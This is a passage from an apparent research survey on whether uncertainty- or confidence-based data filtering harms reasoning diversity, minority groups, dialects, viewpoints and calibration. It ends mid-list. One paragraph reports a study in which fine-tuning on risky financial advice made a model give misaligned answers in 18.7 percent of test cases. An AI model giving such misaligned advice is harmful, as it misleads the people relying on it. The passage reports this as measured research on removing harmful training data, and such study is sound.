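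*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes settling such cases by testing whether a model solves problems that it previously failed to solve in the same large number of attempts. If it does, its capacity has grown. However, failure in any finite number of attempts does not prove that a problem was out of reach. A solution that occurs once in 10,000 attempts has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing among 256. Training that makes this solution common could count as sharpening or as a new ability, depending on how many attempts the test allows.

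The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Training a model on its own ordinary samples tends to narrow the range of its reasoning, and the methods that widened that range mostly added something, such as hints or more exploration. Majority-vote training adds nothing from outside and has no answer key to correct it, so it carries a greater risk of narrowing.

### Dropping problems the model never solves

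A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so dropping such problems saves the computation spent on them. Zhu and Han found that Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition problems. Removing those problems would save about 7 percent of the attempts in each pass.

Keeping the problems in training achieved little. After 1,200 steps of ordinary training on all 2,000 problems, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than 75 percent of the 147. But *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard problems often go unsolved for many steps and then abruptly become solvable, and that a run of zero rewards does not show which problems are close to that point. A filter based on solve rates would drop those problems along with the hopeless ones.

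A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 136 of the 147 problems, so their difficulty was rarely due to a wrong reference answer. When Zhu and Han showed the smaller model the first quarter of the stronger model's solution, the share it solved within eight attempts rose from 2.2 to 34.0 percent. Similarly, *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that a model solved 78 of 98 problems it had always failed when its prompt included a simpler related problem.

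Zhu and Han then trained the model on 128 of the problems while gradually withdrawing the hints. Each time a problem came up, the model saw a random number of solution steps, up to a limit, and made eight attempts. The limit started at the full worked solution. If at least half of the attempts succeeded, the number of steps shown became the new limit, which never rose again. The table gives average accuracy over several attempts.

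| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Nine tests | 22 similar problems the original model never solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 0.6% |
| All 2,000 problems, no hints | 44.3% | 23.9% |
| 128 unsolved problems, with hints | 47.3% | 31.8% |

A solve-rate filter would have deleted all 128 problems, yet with hints they were more useful than the whole collection. But the improvement depends on reasoning from a stronger model. Some developers already use hints this way. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding partial outlines of the reasoning to hard problems and revealing less as the model improves.

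### Checking the reasoning from outside

An independent check can accept a correct solution no matter how low the model's confidence in it was. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that rewards become more vulnerable to miscalibration, shared errors and exploitation as they rely less on independent evidence.

In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) tested such a check on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each problem, trained on those that passed a filter, and repeated the process for five rounds. The strictest filter required a correct answer and recalculated the arithmetic with a computer-algebra program. It also checked for values that changed without explanation and for impossible quantities, such as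 a negative number of people.

| Solutions kept | Share kept in round 1 | GSM8K accuracy after five rounds | MATH-500 accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 12.5% | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Majority answer | 80% | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Correct answer | 78% | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Correct answer and checked steps | 52% | 91.0% | 51.2% |

The model started at 80.5 percent on GSM8K and 45.5 percent on MATH-500, a harder set of problems. Majority selection did almost as well as checking the answers, probably because the majority was usually right on these easy problems. Checking the steps added another five points. The experiment didn't measure whether unusual methods survived. Its checks also suit arithmetic much better than geometry or open-ended arguments.

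Lu and colleagues still used internal confidence but compared solutions more strictly. Their method sorts each solution's tokens by self-certainty into ten groups, then compares solutions group by group. A solution beats a rival if it wins at least eight of the ten comparisons, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of its rivals. On three models, the final version had a higher average accuracy than Intuitor's best version. In separate runs with two models, pass@8 also rose on all seven tests, so an internal reward doesn't always narrow what a model can solve, at least within eight attempts.

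### Rewarding novelty and varying the samples

EVOL-RL, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, keeps the majority vote but adds a reward for solutions that differ from the others. It converts each solution's reasoning into a vector and computes

novelty = 1 − (s + m) / 2

where s is the average similarity to solutions on the same side of the vote and m is the highest similarity to any other solution. If s is 0.6 and m is 0.8, the novelty is 0.3. After rescaling, majority solutions earn between 0.5 and 1, and minority solutions earn between −1 and −0.5. Two further changes keep the model's entropy from falling too quickly and allow larger updates in favour of rare, high-reward solutions.

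EVOL-RL had a higher pass@16 than the base model in 29 of the 30 combinations. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on a set of 500 maths problems, its pass@16 on AIME 2024 was 43.2 percent, compared with 32.4 for the base model and 28.0 for plain majority voting. Removing the novelty reward lowered the score to 27.0, and removing only the change that allows larger updates lowered it to 31.8. A correct minority solution still gets a lower reward than any wrong majority solution, so EVOL-RL slows the loss of correct minority solutions but doesn't remove the cause.

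In September 2026, Gurung and colleagues changed how a model produces its training data by having Qwen3-4B-Instruct list several approaches to a programming problem and then write a solution using each one. In a variant called GROOT, the model draws a tree of possible decisions and follows different paths through it. They trained on problems the model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The table shows the results on similarly hard problems from two other collections.

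| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions from 4 ordinary samples per problem | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions from 64 ordinary samples per problem | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Correct solutions from 4 listed approaches per problem | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Incorrect solutions from 4 listed approaches per problem | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

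In one experiment, varied but incorrect solutions were better training data than correct solutions from ordinary sampling. They also beat ordinary samples from a model with 235 billion parameters. The ordinary samples were filtered for correctness rather than confidence, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm done by a confidence filter. But it shows that a filter can select only from what the model produces, and that ordinary sampling produces too little variety on hard problems.

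### Novel reasoning

All of these experiments measure varied or occasional solutions to problems that people have already solved, not reasoning that is new to the field. Pass@k gives the same credit for a textbook method as for an original one. EVOL-RL compares a solution only with the model's other attempts, and Gurung and colleagues' experiment uses approaches that the model could already list.

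Zhu and Han used hints to teach a model problems it had failed in 64 attempts. These problems come closer to testing unusual reasoning, but a stronger model supplied the method. Gurung and colleagues also tested plans for the next part of a story. They scored each plan by how much it helped a model predict what the author had written, so an original plan that took the story elsewhere would score badly.

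The effect of confidence training on original reasoning has to be inferred. A new line of argument is likely to be improbable under the model that produces it, so a vote or a probability score would tend to reject it. But confidence training might also make routine steps more reliable, which helps with any long argument. An argument with 20 independent steps is correct throughout 12 percent of the time if each step has a 0.90 probability of being correct, and 67 percent of the time if that probability rises to 0.98.

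A direct test would need problems without known solutions and a way to verify any solutions the models find. Formal mathematics offers both, and a proof checker can verify any valid proof, however unusual. Researchers could train copies of one model with and without a confidence filter, give them the same number of attempts, and compare how many problems they solve and which methods they use.

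## Which groups and viewpoints does an uncertainty filter remove?

Experiments on classifiers show that uncertainty filters can remove entire classes of image, or the unusual members of a class, while average accuracy stays high. The evidence on dialects comes mostly from other kinds of filter, and the loss of political or moral opinions is largely inferred.

### Classes that disappear

Vysogorets and colleagues compared several pruning methods by worst-class accuracy, a network's accuracy on the class it classifies least accurately. One of them, dynamic uncertainty, keeps the images whose predictions fluctuate most during training. Its average accuracy was among the best with one network on CIFAR-100 and another on ImageNet, but its worst-class accuracy was very low. When it kept 10 percent of CIFAR-100, it removed every image from some classes.

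When the method kept little data, it removed the most images from the classes that a network trained on the full data classified least accurately. This may follow from its formula, which measures how much the probability a network gives an image's label varies across epochs. A hard image that stays near 0.1 varies as little as an easy image that stays near 0.9, so the method discards both. A filter that keeps only confident examples would also discard the hard image.

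Other scores did less harm. Keeping the hardest images, as ranked by EL2N or counts of forgetting events, tended to remove more from the easy classes. Vysogorets and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pote and others in which using EL2N to remove only 10 to 20 percent of the data raised accuracy on the weakest classes above its full-data level. Sorscher and colleagues removed 20 percent of ImageNet using three scores, and accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes stayed close to its full-data level. These rules favour hard images, so neither result applies directly to a filter that removes confusing ones.

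### A model with two classes

Vysogorets and colleagues use a simple model to explain how pruning affects the worst class. Each example is a single number x. Class 0 follows a normal distribution with mean μ₀ = −1 and standard deviation σ₀ = 0.5. Class 1 has mean μ₁ = 1 and standard deviation σ₁ = 1, so it is more spread out and harder to classify. The classes are equally common. A classifier chooses a threshold t and assigns every x above it to class 1, which gives the error rates

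R₀(t) = Φ((μ₀ − t) / σ₀) and R₁(t) = Φ((t − μ₁) / σ₁)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Ordinary training minimises the average error, which is lowest at a threshold of about −0.17. The error is then 4.8 percent for class 0 and 12.1 percent for class 1. To make the worse of the two errors as small as possible, the classifier has to equalise them, which happens at

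t = (μ₀σ₁ + μ₁σ₀) / (σ₀ + σ₁) = −0.33

Both errors are then 9.1 percent, and the average error rises only from about 8.5 to 9.1 percent.

A developer can move the trained threshold to −0.33 by setting the class sizes in the ratio σ₀ to σ₁, which here is one to two. To halve a dataset with 200 examples of each class, the developer would keep about 67 randomly chosen examples from class 0 and 133 from class 1.

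The random choice within each class matters. Suppose a rule instead deletes every example within 0.5 of its class mean, because those are the most typical. It removes 68 percent of class 0 and 38 percent of class 1, so the remaining examples are close to the ideal ratio of one to two. But the best threshold stays at −0.17 because the rule deletes nothing near it. A small shift in either direction adds exactly as many errors as before.

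A filter that drops the examples this classifier gets wrong would remove 4.8 percent of class 0 and 12.1 percent of class 1. It would remove a larger share of the harder class, contrary to the recommendation in the analysis.

### Class quotas

The DRoP method sets a quota for each class and then prunes at random within the class. The share of class k that it keeps is

dₖ = d · (1 − rₖ) / Z

where d is the share of the whole dataset to keep, rₖ is a preliminary network's accuracy on class k, and Z is the average of 1 − rₖ over all examples. Suppose two classes of equal size have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, and the developer wants to keep half the data. DRoP keeps 20 percent of the first class and 80 percent of the second. If a quota comes out above 1, the method keeps the whole class and shares the surplus among the others.

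When DRoP removed half of CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy rose from 35.8 to 45.4 percent, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 percent. Training on all the data with extra weight on the difficult classes raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points.

The quotas do not work on every dataset. *RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) compared eight pruning methods on six datasets. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of some of the methods with half of the images removed.

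| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 84.5% | 20.7% |
| Random, with a new sample in each epoch | 84.2% | 22.7% |
| UCB, which selects by uncertainty | 80.2% | 0% |
| DRoP quotas | 71.8% | 0% |
| RCAP | 84.4% | 24.0% |

With UCB, the network still classified 80 percent of the images correctly, but it got every image in at least one class wrong. On three other datasets, UCB did no better than guessing, so training may have failed there.

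DRoP's poor result may be due to its formula, which gives a quota of zero to any class that the preliminary network classifies perfectly. Among 1,000 classes, there may be several of those. The quotas did far better on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in 13 very unequal classes. With 90 percent of the images removed, worst-class accuracy was 65.1 percent with DRoP's quotas and 3.4 percent with random sampling.

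RCAP recalculates its quotas in every epoch from the total loss on each class, so a class gets more images as soon as the network starts to do badly on it. It had the highest worst-class accuracy on every dataset and pruning level.

### Small groups within a class

A filter can remove a class's unusual members while the class stays the same size. In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, 95 percent of the waterbirds appear against water and 95 percent of the landbirds against land. A network can classify most pictures correctly from the background alone and then fail on waterbirds that are on land. Researchers call such a misleading clue a spurious correlation and measure its effect by worst-group accuracy, which here is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

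Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues tested a rule that closely resembles a filter for certainty in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025). They scored the difficulty of examples in ten datasets using EL2N, balanced the classes, and kept the easiest or the hardest 40 percent. Keeping the easiest examples gave lower worst-group accuracy than random selection on nine of the ten datasets. The table shows five of them.

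| Dataset | Random | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 30.2% | 74.6% |
| MetaShift (photographs with misleading backgrounds) | 73.8% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| CivilComments (toxicity of online comments) | 77.4% | 43.2% | 63.0% |
| MultiNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 58.9% | 79.0% | 38.3% |

CelebA is the exception, and the study doesn't explain why. On the two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI, random selection beat both rules, so keeping the hardest examples does not always help. Some selections also lowered average accuracy by ten points or more, so the harm was not always limited to the small groups.

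The loss occurs because examples that break the usual pattern tend to get high EL2N scores. The team measured how strongly a feature a goes with a class y using the ratio P(a | y) / P(a), and took its highest value in the dataset. With two classes of equal size, this value can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if some feature appears in only one class. In a set of car pictures, the value was 1.92 for a random tenth, 1.54 for the hardest tenth and 2.0 for the easiest tenth. The easiest tenth had therefore lost nearly all the pictures in at least one group that broke the pattern.

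Entropy also identified the pattern-breaking examples much better than chance on the five datasets in the main comparison. A filter that keeps low-entropy examples would therefore tend to remove the pattern-breaking ones too.

### Minority labels that look like mistakes

People in a small group may also label an example differently from the majority. In the earlier 70/30 example, a cut-off of 0.5 on the label's probability removes every minority label, whether it was a slip or a considered judgement. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether automatic methods can tell the two apart.

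Four annotators judged 500 sentence pairs from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed. They decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or left it open, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own reason in this review.

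Errors were sometimes hard to distinguish from differences of opinion. In one example, a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents according to the text, and could cost as much as $5 according to the second sentence. One annotator chose "contradiction" and later rejected the reason for that label, but two of the other three accepted it.

By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. Each method then ranked the labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision is higher when the errors are nearer the top of the ranking, and the last column shows how many of the 100 most suspicious labels were errors.

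| Basis of the ranking | Average precision | Errors in top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| GPT-3.5, shown the annotators' reasons | 17.6% | 21 |
| Training history similar to that of known errors | 17.7% | 18 |
| Variation in the label's probability during training | 22.3% | 23 |
| Low average probability during training | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4, shown the annotators' reasons | 31.3% | 46 |
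| Few votes among 100 crowd workers | 32.5% | 35 |
| Few votes among the four annotators | 40.8% | 42 |
| Few approvals from the other annotators | 46.5% | 47 |

Low average probability, the confidence measure from dataset cartography, comes closest to an uncertainty filter. Of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspicious, about 76 were not errors, and roughly 50 were valid labels for sentence pairs with more than one valid answer. Deleting those 100 labels would have removed about twice as many legitimate disagreements as mistakes.

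A label is still somewhat more likely to be wrong if few annotators chose it. Ranking labels by the four annotators' votes gave higher average precision than any automatic method, although 58 of the 100 labels ranked most likely to be wrong were not errors. Breaking ties by the model's average probability raised average precision to 50.4 percent, so the model's confidence added useful information.

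The test was difficult for the methods that track training, because they used a small model trained on only these 878 labels and the sentence pairs came from a collection built around disagreement. The task also involved logic rather than politics or morals, where annotators may disagree for more stable reasons.

### Modelling the people who disagree

Some researchers keep minority labels and model the people who gave them. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate the toxicity of a new comment. A developer chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system repeatedly draws matching annotators and combines their predicted ratings.

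In a trial, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries. Compared with the dataset's mix of annotators, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. They changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments. That figure measures how much a classifier's verdicts depend on whose labels it learns, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better.

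Modelling every annotator is expensive, and some datasets have thousands. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group annotators by how often they agree:

1. For each pair of annotators, the method measures agreement on the examples that both labelled. For tasks with a single label, it uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If two people agree on 80 percent of comments and chance would give 50 percent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.
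2. A clustering algorithm puts annotators with high agreement together. For Nigerian Pidgin, for example, 11 annotators formed three clusters.
3. Each cluster takes its own majority vote on each example, and a model learns to predict all the clusters' votes.

Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech, this worked better than training on a single majority vote or modelling each annotator separately. However, Belay and colleagues scored the predictions against the overall majority label, so the improvement shows that minority judgements help a model predict the majority label, not that the model represents the minority well.

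*Voices in a Crowd* (Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas, 2024) addresses political viewpoints more directly. In one of its datasets, 784 people, 44 percent of them left-leaning and 27 percent right-leaning, judged whether sentences from news articles were biased. The researchers trained models to predict each person's judgements without personal details, then clustered the models' internal representations. With the best model, 7 of 19 clusters differed clearly from the whole dataset in political leaning, and 4 differed in education. Some clusters captured a minority within a minority, such as highly educated people on the right. A rule that compares each label only with the majority would not distinguish between such groups.

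All three methods need the original labels with a record of who gave each one. If a filter has deleted the labels to which a model assigned low probability, these methods have much less disagreement to learn from.

### Dialects, languages and named people

For ordinary text, the best evidence concerns African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "He be driving" describes a habit. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 filters on web pages that a classifier had identified as either African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language.

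The 16 filters included language detectors, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers, ratings by language models and perplexity under simple word-sequence models. Only the perplexity filters measure uncertainty about the text, so the total doesn't show how uncertainty filters behave. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their reference texts, which is surprising because Wikipedia's language is formal.

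The test may also overstate the effect on the dialect. It used pages that the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8. When native speakers checked a sample from a different corpus, they found features of the dialect in only 31 percent of texts with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23 percent of those above 0.9. Many of the misidentified texts in that corpus were lists of search terms and artists' names, which a filter should remove.

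The dialect was rare in all 12 corpora the team examined. It made up an estimated 0.18 percent of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which a classifier selects for educational value. That is about a 200-fold difference, though the two corpora also differ in ways other than filtering.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) counts the names of men and women of Western and post-colonial origin in web text before and after filtering. A quality filter based on Wikipedia removed between 11 and 17 percent of the names, depending on the group, and another based on a collection of web text removed between 33 and 45 percent. Both are quality filters, so the figures indicate only that filtering can affect groups unequally, not which groups an uncertainty filter would affect most.

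*BhashaKritika* had to raise its perplexity limits for some Indian languages because they were removing good text. Its scoring model was a simple one that predicts each word from the previous four. A single limit for all languages could remove more good text, especially if the scoring model was trained on little text in some of them.

### Political and moral opinions

Researchers have shown that filtering data by a model's uncertainty can remove classes and small groups, and that a low probability is a poor way to tell a mistaken label from a legitimate minority one. They do not appear to have filtered text this way and then tested which political or moral views the trained model can represent. We can therefore only infer that these filters may also remove minority opinions from ordinary text, and the inference is stronger for short labels than for long documents.

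An unpopular opinion in standard prose may pass a perplexity filter that rejects a common opinion in dialect. The unpopular conclusion may make only one word improbable, which, like a single rare name, hardly changes the perplexity of a long passage. If unfamiliar grammar and spelling halve the probability of every token, the perplexity doubles. When the opinion is the whole answer, as with a label or a one-word reply, there are no other words to offset its low probability.

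There is also evidence that removing examples of a viewpoint may not remove it from a model. In 2026, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on about 25,000 examples. They studied seven traits, including a liberal lean, presenting both sides, and refusing harmful requests. For each trait, they used a language-model judge, probes and other methods to rank the examples by their estimated contribution to it, then removed the top 10 or 25 percent and trained the model again.

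This reduced most traits, including the liberal lean, no more than removing the same number of examples at random did, though it reduced refusal more. The ranking methods can still be useful. In a control experiment, the team trained the model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones, which made 18.7 percent of its answers to test questions misaligned. Removing half the examples at random lowered this to 13.9 percent, while removing the half that the judge ranked highest lowered it to zero.

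Rosser and Lee suggest that most of the traits were already present before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Training on coding problems alone also produced the liberal lean. When they started from an earlier checkpoint, which had seen less text written in the style of an assistant, filtering worked somewhat better on the two traits they tested.

If this explanation is right, an uncertainty filter in fine-tuning would rarely erase a viewpoint the model had learned in pretraining, and filters on pretraining text would matter more. But the experiment used only 1 percent of the original fine-tuning data and trained only a small set of added weights. The team also chose examples by trait, not by uncertainty, and the traits were widespread chatbot habits. A view that appears in only a few documents may be much easier to lose.

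## Does a model trained on filtered data still know when it is unsure?

Training a model on examples it already finds easy tends to make it overconfident, and removing low-confidence examples can leave it unable to report doubt. Few experiments test this directly, and some kinds of pruning have improved calibration. A filter can affect the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, the confidence it states in words (such as "95 percent"), and its tendency to hedge and correct itself as it reasons, and it can worsen one of these while improving another.

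### Why accuracy can hide the damage

Accuracy depends only on which answer a model gives. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.99, accuracy stays the same but the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.01. Training therefore keeps raising confidence after accuracy has stopped improving, and the model's confidence in wrong answers can rise too. Removing the minority labels in the 70/30 example also raised confidence but not accuracy.

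Stated confidence is written separately from the answer, so a model can learn to write "95 percent" every time without changing any of its answers. Hedging improves accuracy only when there is an error to catch, so a test of familiar problems, on which the model makes few errors, may show no harm when the model stops hedging.

### Fine-tuning on known facts

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, come closest to testing how a filter for known facts affects a model's probabilities. They sorted multiple-choice science questions into known and unknown, using the method of Gekhman and colleagues, and fine-tuned Llama3-8B on six mixtures of equal size. Calibration error grew with the share of known questions, and was already higher with one fifth known questions than with none. Accuracy followed no clear trend. They found the same calibration pattern with three other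 models and on mathematical and medical questions.

When the model trained on known questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it would be 0.5 if confidence were unrelated to correctness. Late in training, AUROC was 0.77 for the model trained on known questions and 0.85 for the one trained on unknown questions.

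Removing unknown facts can make answers more accurate and refusals more frequent, but it may also make the probabilities the model assigns to the answers it does give less reliable. Removing known facts instead does not reliably fix this. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of the known examples, calibration improved on one dataset and got worse on another.

The CogCalib method keeps all the data. It adds a penalty for overconfidence on examples whose loss is below a threshold, and trains on the others as usual. This reduced Llama3-8B's calibration error by an average of 57 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

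### Stated confidence

A filter can also teach a model to state the same confidence every time, as *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, April 2026) found with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Before training, the model answered 57.2 percent of a set of trivia questions correctly but stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7 percent of its answers. Its internal states were more informative, with a probe on a middle layer reaching an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.55 for the stated confidence.

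Cacioli tried to train the model to report this uncertainty. The model answered each of 2,000 other questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set a confidence target, from 5 percent if none were correct to 95 percent if all ten were. Each training example paired the model's most common answer with the target. To avoid training on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the questions whose most common answer was correct, as preregistered. This left 1,107 questions, 963 of which had a target of 95 percent.

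When the plan failed, Cacioli ran an unplanned second experiment on all 2,000 questions, which included 729 with a target of 5 percent.

| Training | Accuracy | Near-maximum confidence stated | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 97.7% | 0.554 |
| Filtered questions | 49.6% | 98.4% | 0.509 |
| All questions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 0.774 |

Accuracy was almost the same with and without the filter, but only the model trained on all the questions gave confidence estimates that separated its right answers from its wrong ones. These estimates were coarse, at either 5 or 95 percent for nearly every answer. Answers given 5 percent were right 22 percent of the time and answers given 95 percent were right 77 percent of the time, so both figures were too extreme. A control with shuffled targets had an AUROC of 0.50, so the improvement did not come from learning the format.

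Cacioli calls examples of uncertainty "the essential training signal" for a model that has to report uncertainty. A model that always reports 95 percent confidence matches 87 percent of the targets in the filtered data, but only 48 percent in the full data. A model trained on the filtered data therefore gains little by learning which questions are hard.

One run on one small model cannot establish Cacioli's conclusion that filters of this kind guarantee failure. The filter also used reference answers, so it did not select on uncertainty alone. But if a developer used agreement among samples both to choose the questions and to set the targets, the filter would necessarily remove the low targets.

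Stated confidence can also rise without any such filter. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, August 2026) compares three base models with versions that developers had tuned to follow instructions, using three multiple-choice tests. In all nine comparisons, the tuned model spread its probability less widely, stated higher confidence, and had a higher calibration error in its probabilities. Accuracy changed less consistently. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, the calibration error rose from 4.4 to 21.3 percent, although accuracy barely changed.

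The calibration error of stated confidence, however, fell in six of the nine comparisons, usually because the base model had been underconfident. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.2 percent of easy science questions correctly both before and after instruction tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49.2 to 90.4 percent, which is closer to its accuracy. Instruction tuning changes the training data and often the training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, but it does show that a study can't substitute one kind of confidence for the other.

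### Hedging and self-correction

A model continues from the text it has already written, so a doubt expressed in that text can change what it writes next. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by cutting off failed solutions to maths problems partway and adding a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" The phrase did not identify the error, but about 15 percent of the solutions then reached the right answer. Without a phrase, solutions cut off nine tenths of the way through almost never did.

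In four reasoning models, only 24 percent of corrections not prompted by a visible error occurred in solutions that were going wrong. Most of these doubts were false alarms, so removing such passages might seem harmless.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the same team tested training data that expresses little doubt. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 correct solutions that it had written either unaided or with a full solution in view. The model wrote much more confidently when it could see the solution. In a related test, its answers averaged about 9 hedging words with the solution in view and 183 without it.

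| Training data | Average length | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Solutions written unaided | 12,000 tokens | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Solutions written with a solution in view | 2,000 tokens | 20.2% | 65.5% |

A filter that checks only final answers would accept both sets. The confident solutions were also much shorter, so missing steps may explain part of the decline. To isolate the effect of hedging, the team penalised ten words, including "wait" and "perhaps", during reinforcement learning with correct answers. Performance fell again, but less steeply.

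In chemistry, the same kind of training reduced hedging and raised accuracy. The problems came in only six main types, and the test problems resembled the training problems. The team concludes that expressing doubt matters more as problems become more varied and less familiar. They did not filter by uncertainty, but a rule that selects low-entropy solutions would presumably favour confident ones, much as confidence rewards do before performance collapses.

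A model can sometimes hedge less without losing anything. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, October 2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter student model trained on 18,388 chains of reasoning from a larger teacher. The teacher was given the correct diagnosis before writing and sometimes included phrases such as "the ground truth is" followed by the disease. The student reproduced such phrases in 33.9 percent of test cases, although it had not been given the diagnosis, and 89 percent of the diseases it named this way were wrong.

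A simple text filter deleted these phrases from the training data but kept every case. The table compares students trained with and without the filter.

| Average per response | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Self-corrections | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 4.53 | 2.12 |
| Confident assertions | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Accuracy rose from 17.2 to 19.6 percent. Singh and colleagues suggest that the leaked phrases had caused some of the hedging, because the model would mention a supposed ground truth and then argue against it. If so, the filter removed a source of spurious doubt. But it may have removed useful doubt too. The filtered student corrected itself less often than the teacher, which averaged 0.28 self-corrections, and its self-corrections were no longer reliably more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

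Counting hedges can't show whether a model knows when it is unsure, because difficult problems cause both hedging and errors. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) found more hedging in incorrect answers under both training methods it compared. The paper's own method reduced repeated doubt and searches for alternatives but kept explicit checking. A filter that treats every hedging word alike would remove the checking too.

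### Pruning that improved calibration

Patra, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning*, removed the images on which a classifier was least confident and got lower calibration error. They were designing for uses such as medical screening, where people check every prediction below a set confidence. The method tracks a moving average of the network's confidence in each image,

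eⱼ = κ · cⱼ + (1 − κ) · eⱼ₋₁

where cⱼ is the highest probability the network gives to any class in epoch j, and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the latest value. Every few epochs, it removes the same share of each class, starting with the lowest averages.

The method scores each example without using its label, which avoids the most direct form of the distortion in the 70/30 example. It also uses focal loss, which gives little weight to examples the network already predicts well, and a second loss that penalises the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each batch.

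| Dataset | Calibration error, focal loss alone | Calibration error, full method | Test error, focal loss alone | Test error, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.37% | 0.59% | 5.61% | 6.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.25% | 1.74% | 26.56% | 26.57% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.42% | 1.44% | 46.76% | 51.26% |

This is evidence against the idea that removing uncertain examples always harms calibration. But the comparison changes the loss as well as the data, so it doesn't show how much pruning contributed. The results are also averages over whole test sets, which could hide overconfidence on the kinds of image the method removed most.

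Leaving out difficult (high-loss) tokens can also help preserve a language model's stated confidence, but it has a serious drawback. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. They then tested it on common misconceptions and measured its stated confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Ordinary fine-tuning worsened the score by 14.7 points, while a method that excludes high-loss tokens worsened it by only 1.9.

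That method had barely taught the model the new facts. Accuracy on them was 53.8 percent, compared with 53.5 percent before training and 83.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The team's alternative, FINCH, keeps the difficult tokens but takes smaller training steps when the loss is high. It reached 83.3 percent accuracy and worsened the Brier score by 9.1 points.

### Facts seen only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that, under some conditions, a model that generates statements without a prompt has to be miscalibrated to avoid making false ones. The proof covers arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday.

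Calibration has a different meaning here. If we group statements by the probability with which the model generates them, the model is calibrated when each group is as common in its output as in real text. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some facts that will appear in new text are absent from the training data. Their total probability is called the missing mass.
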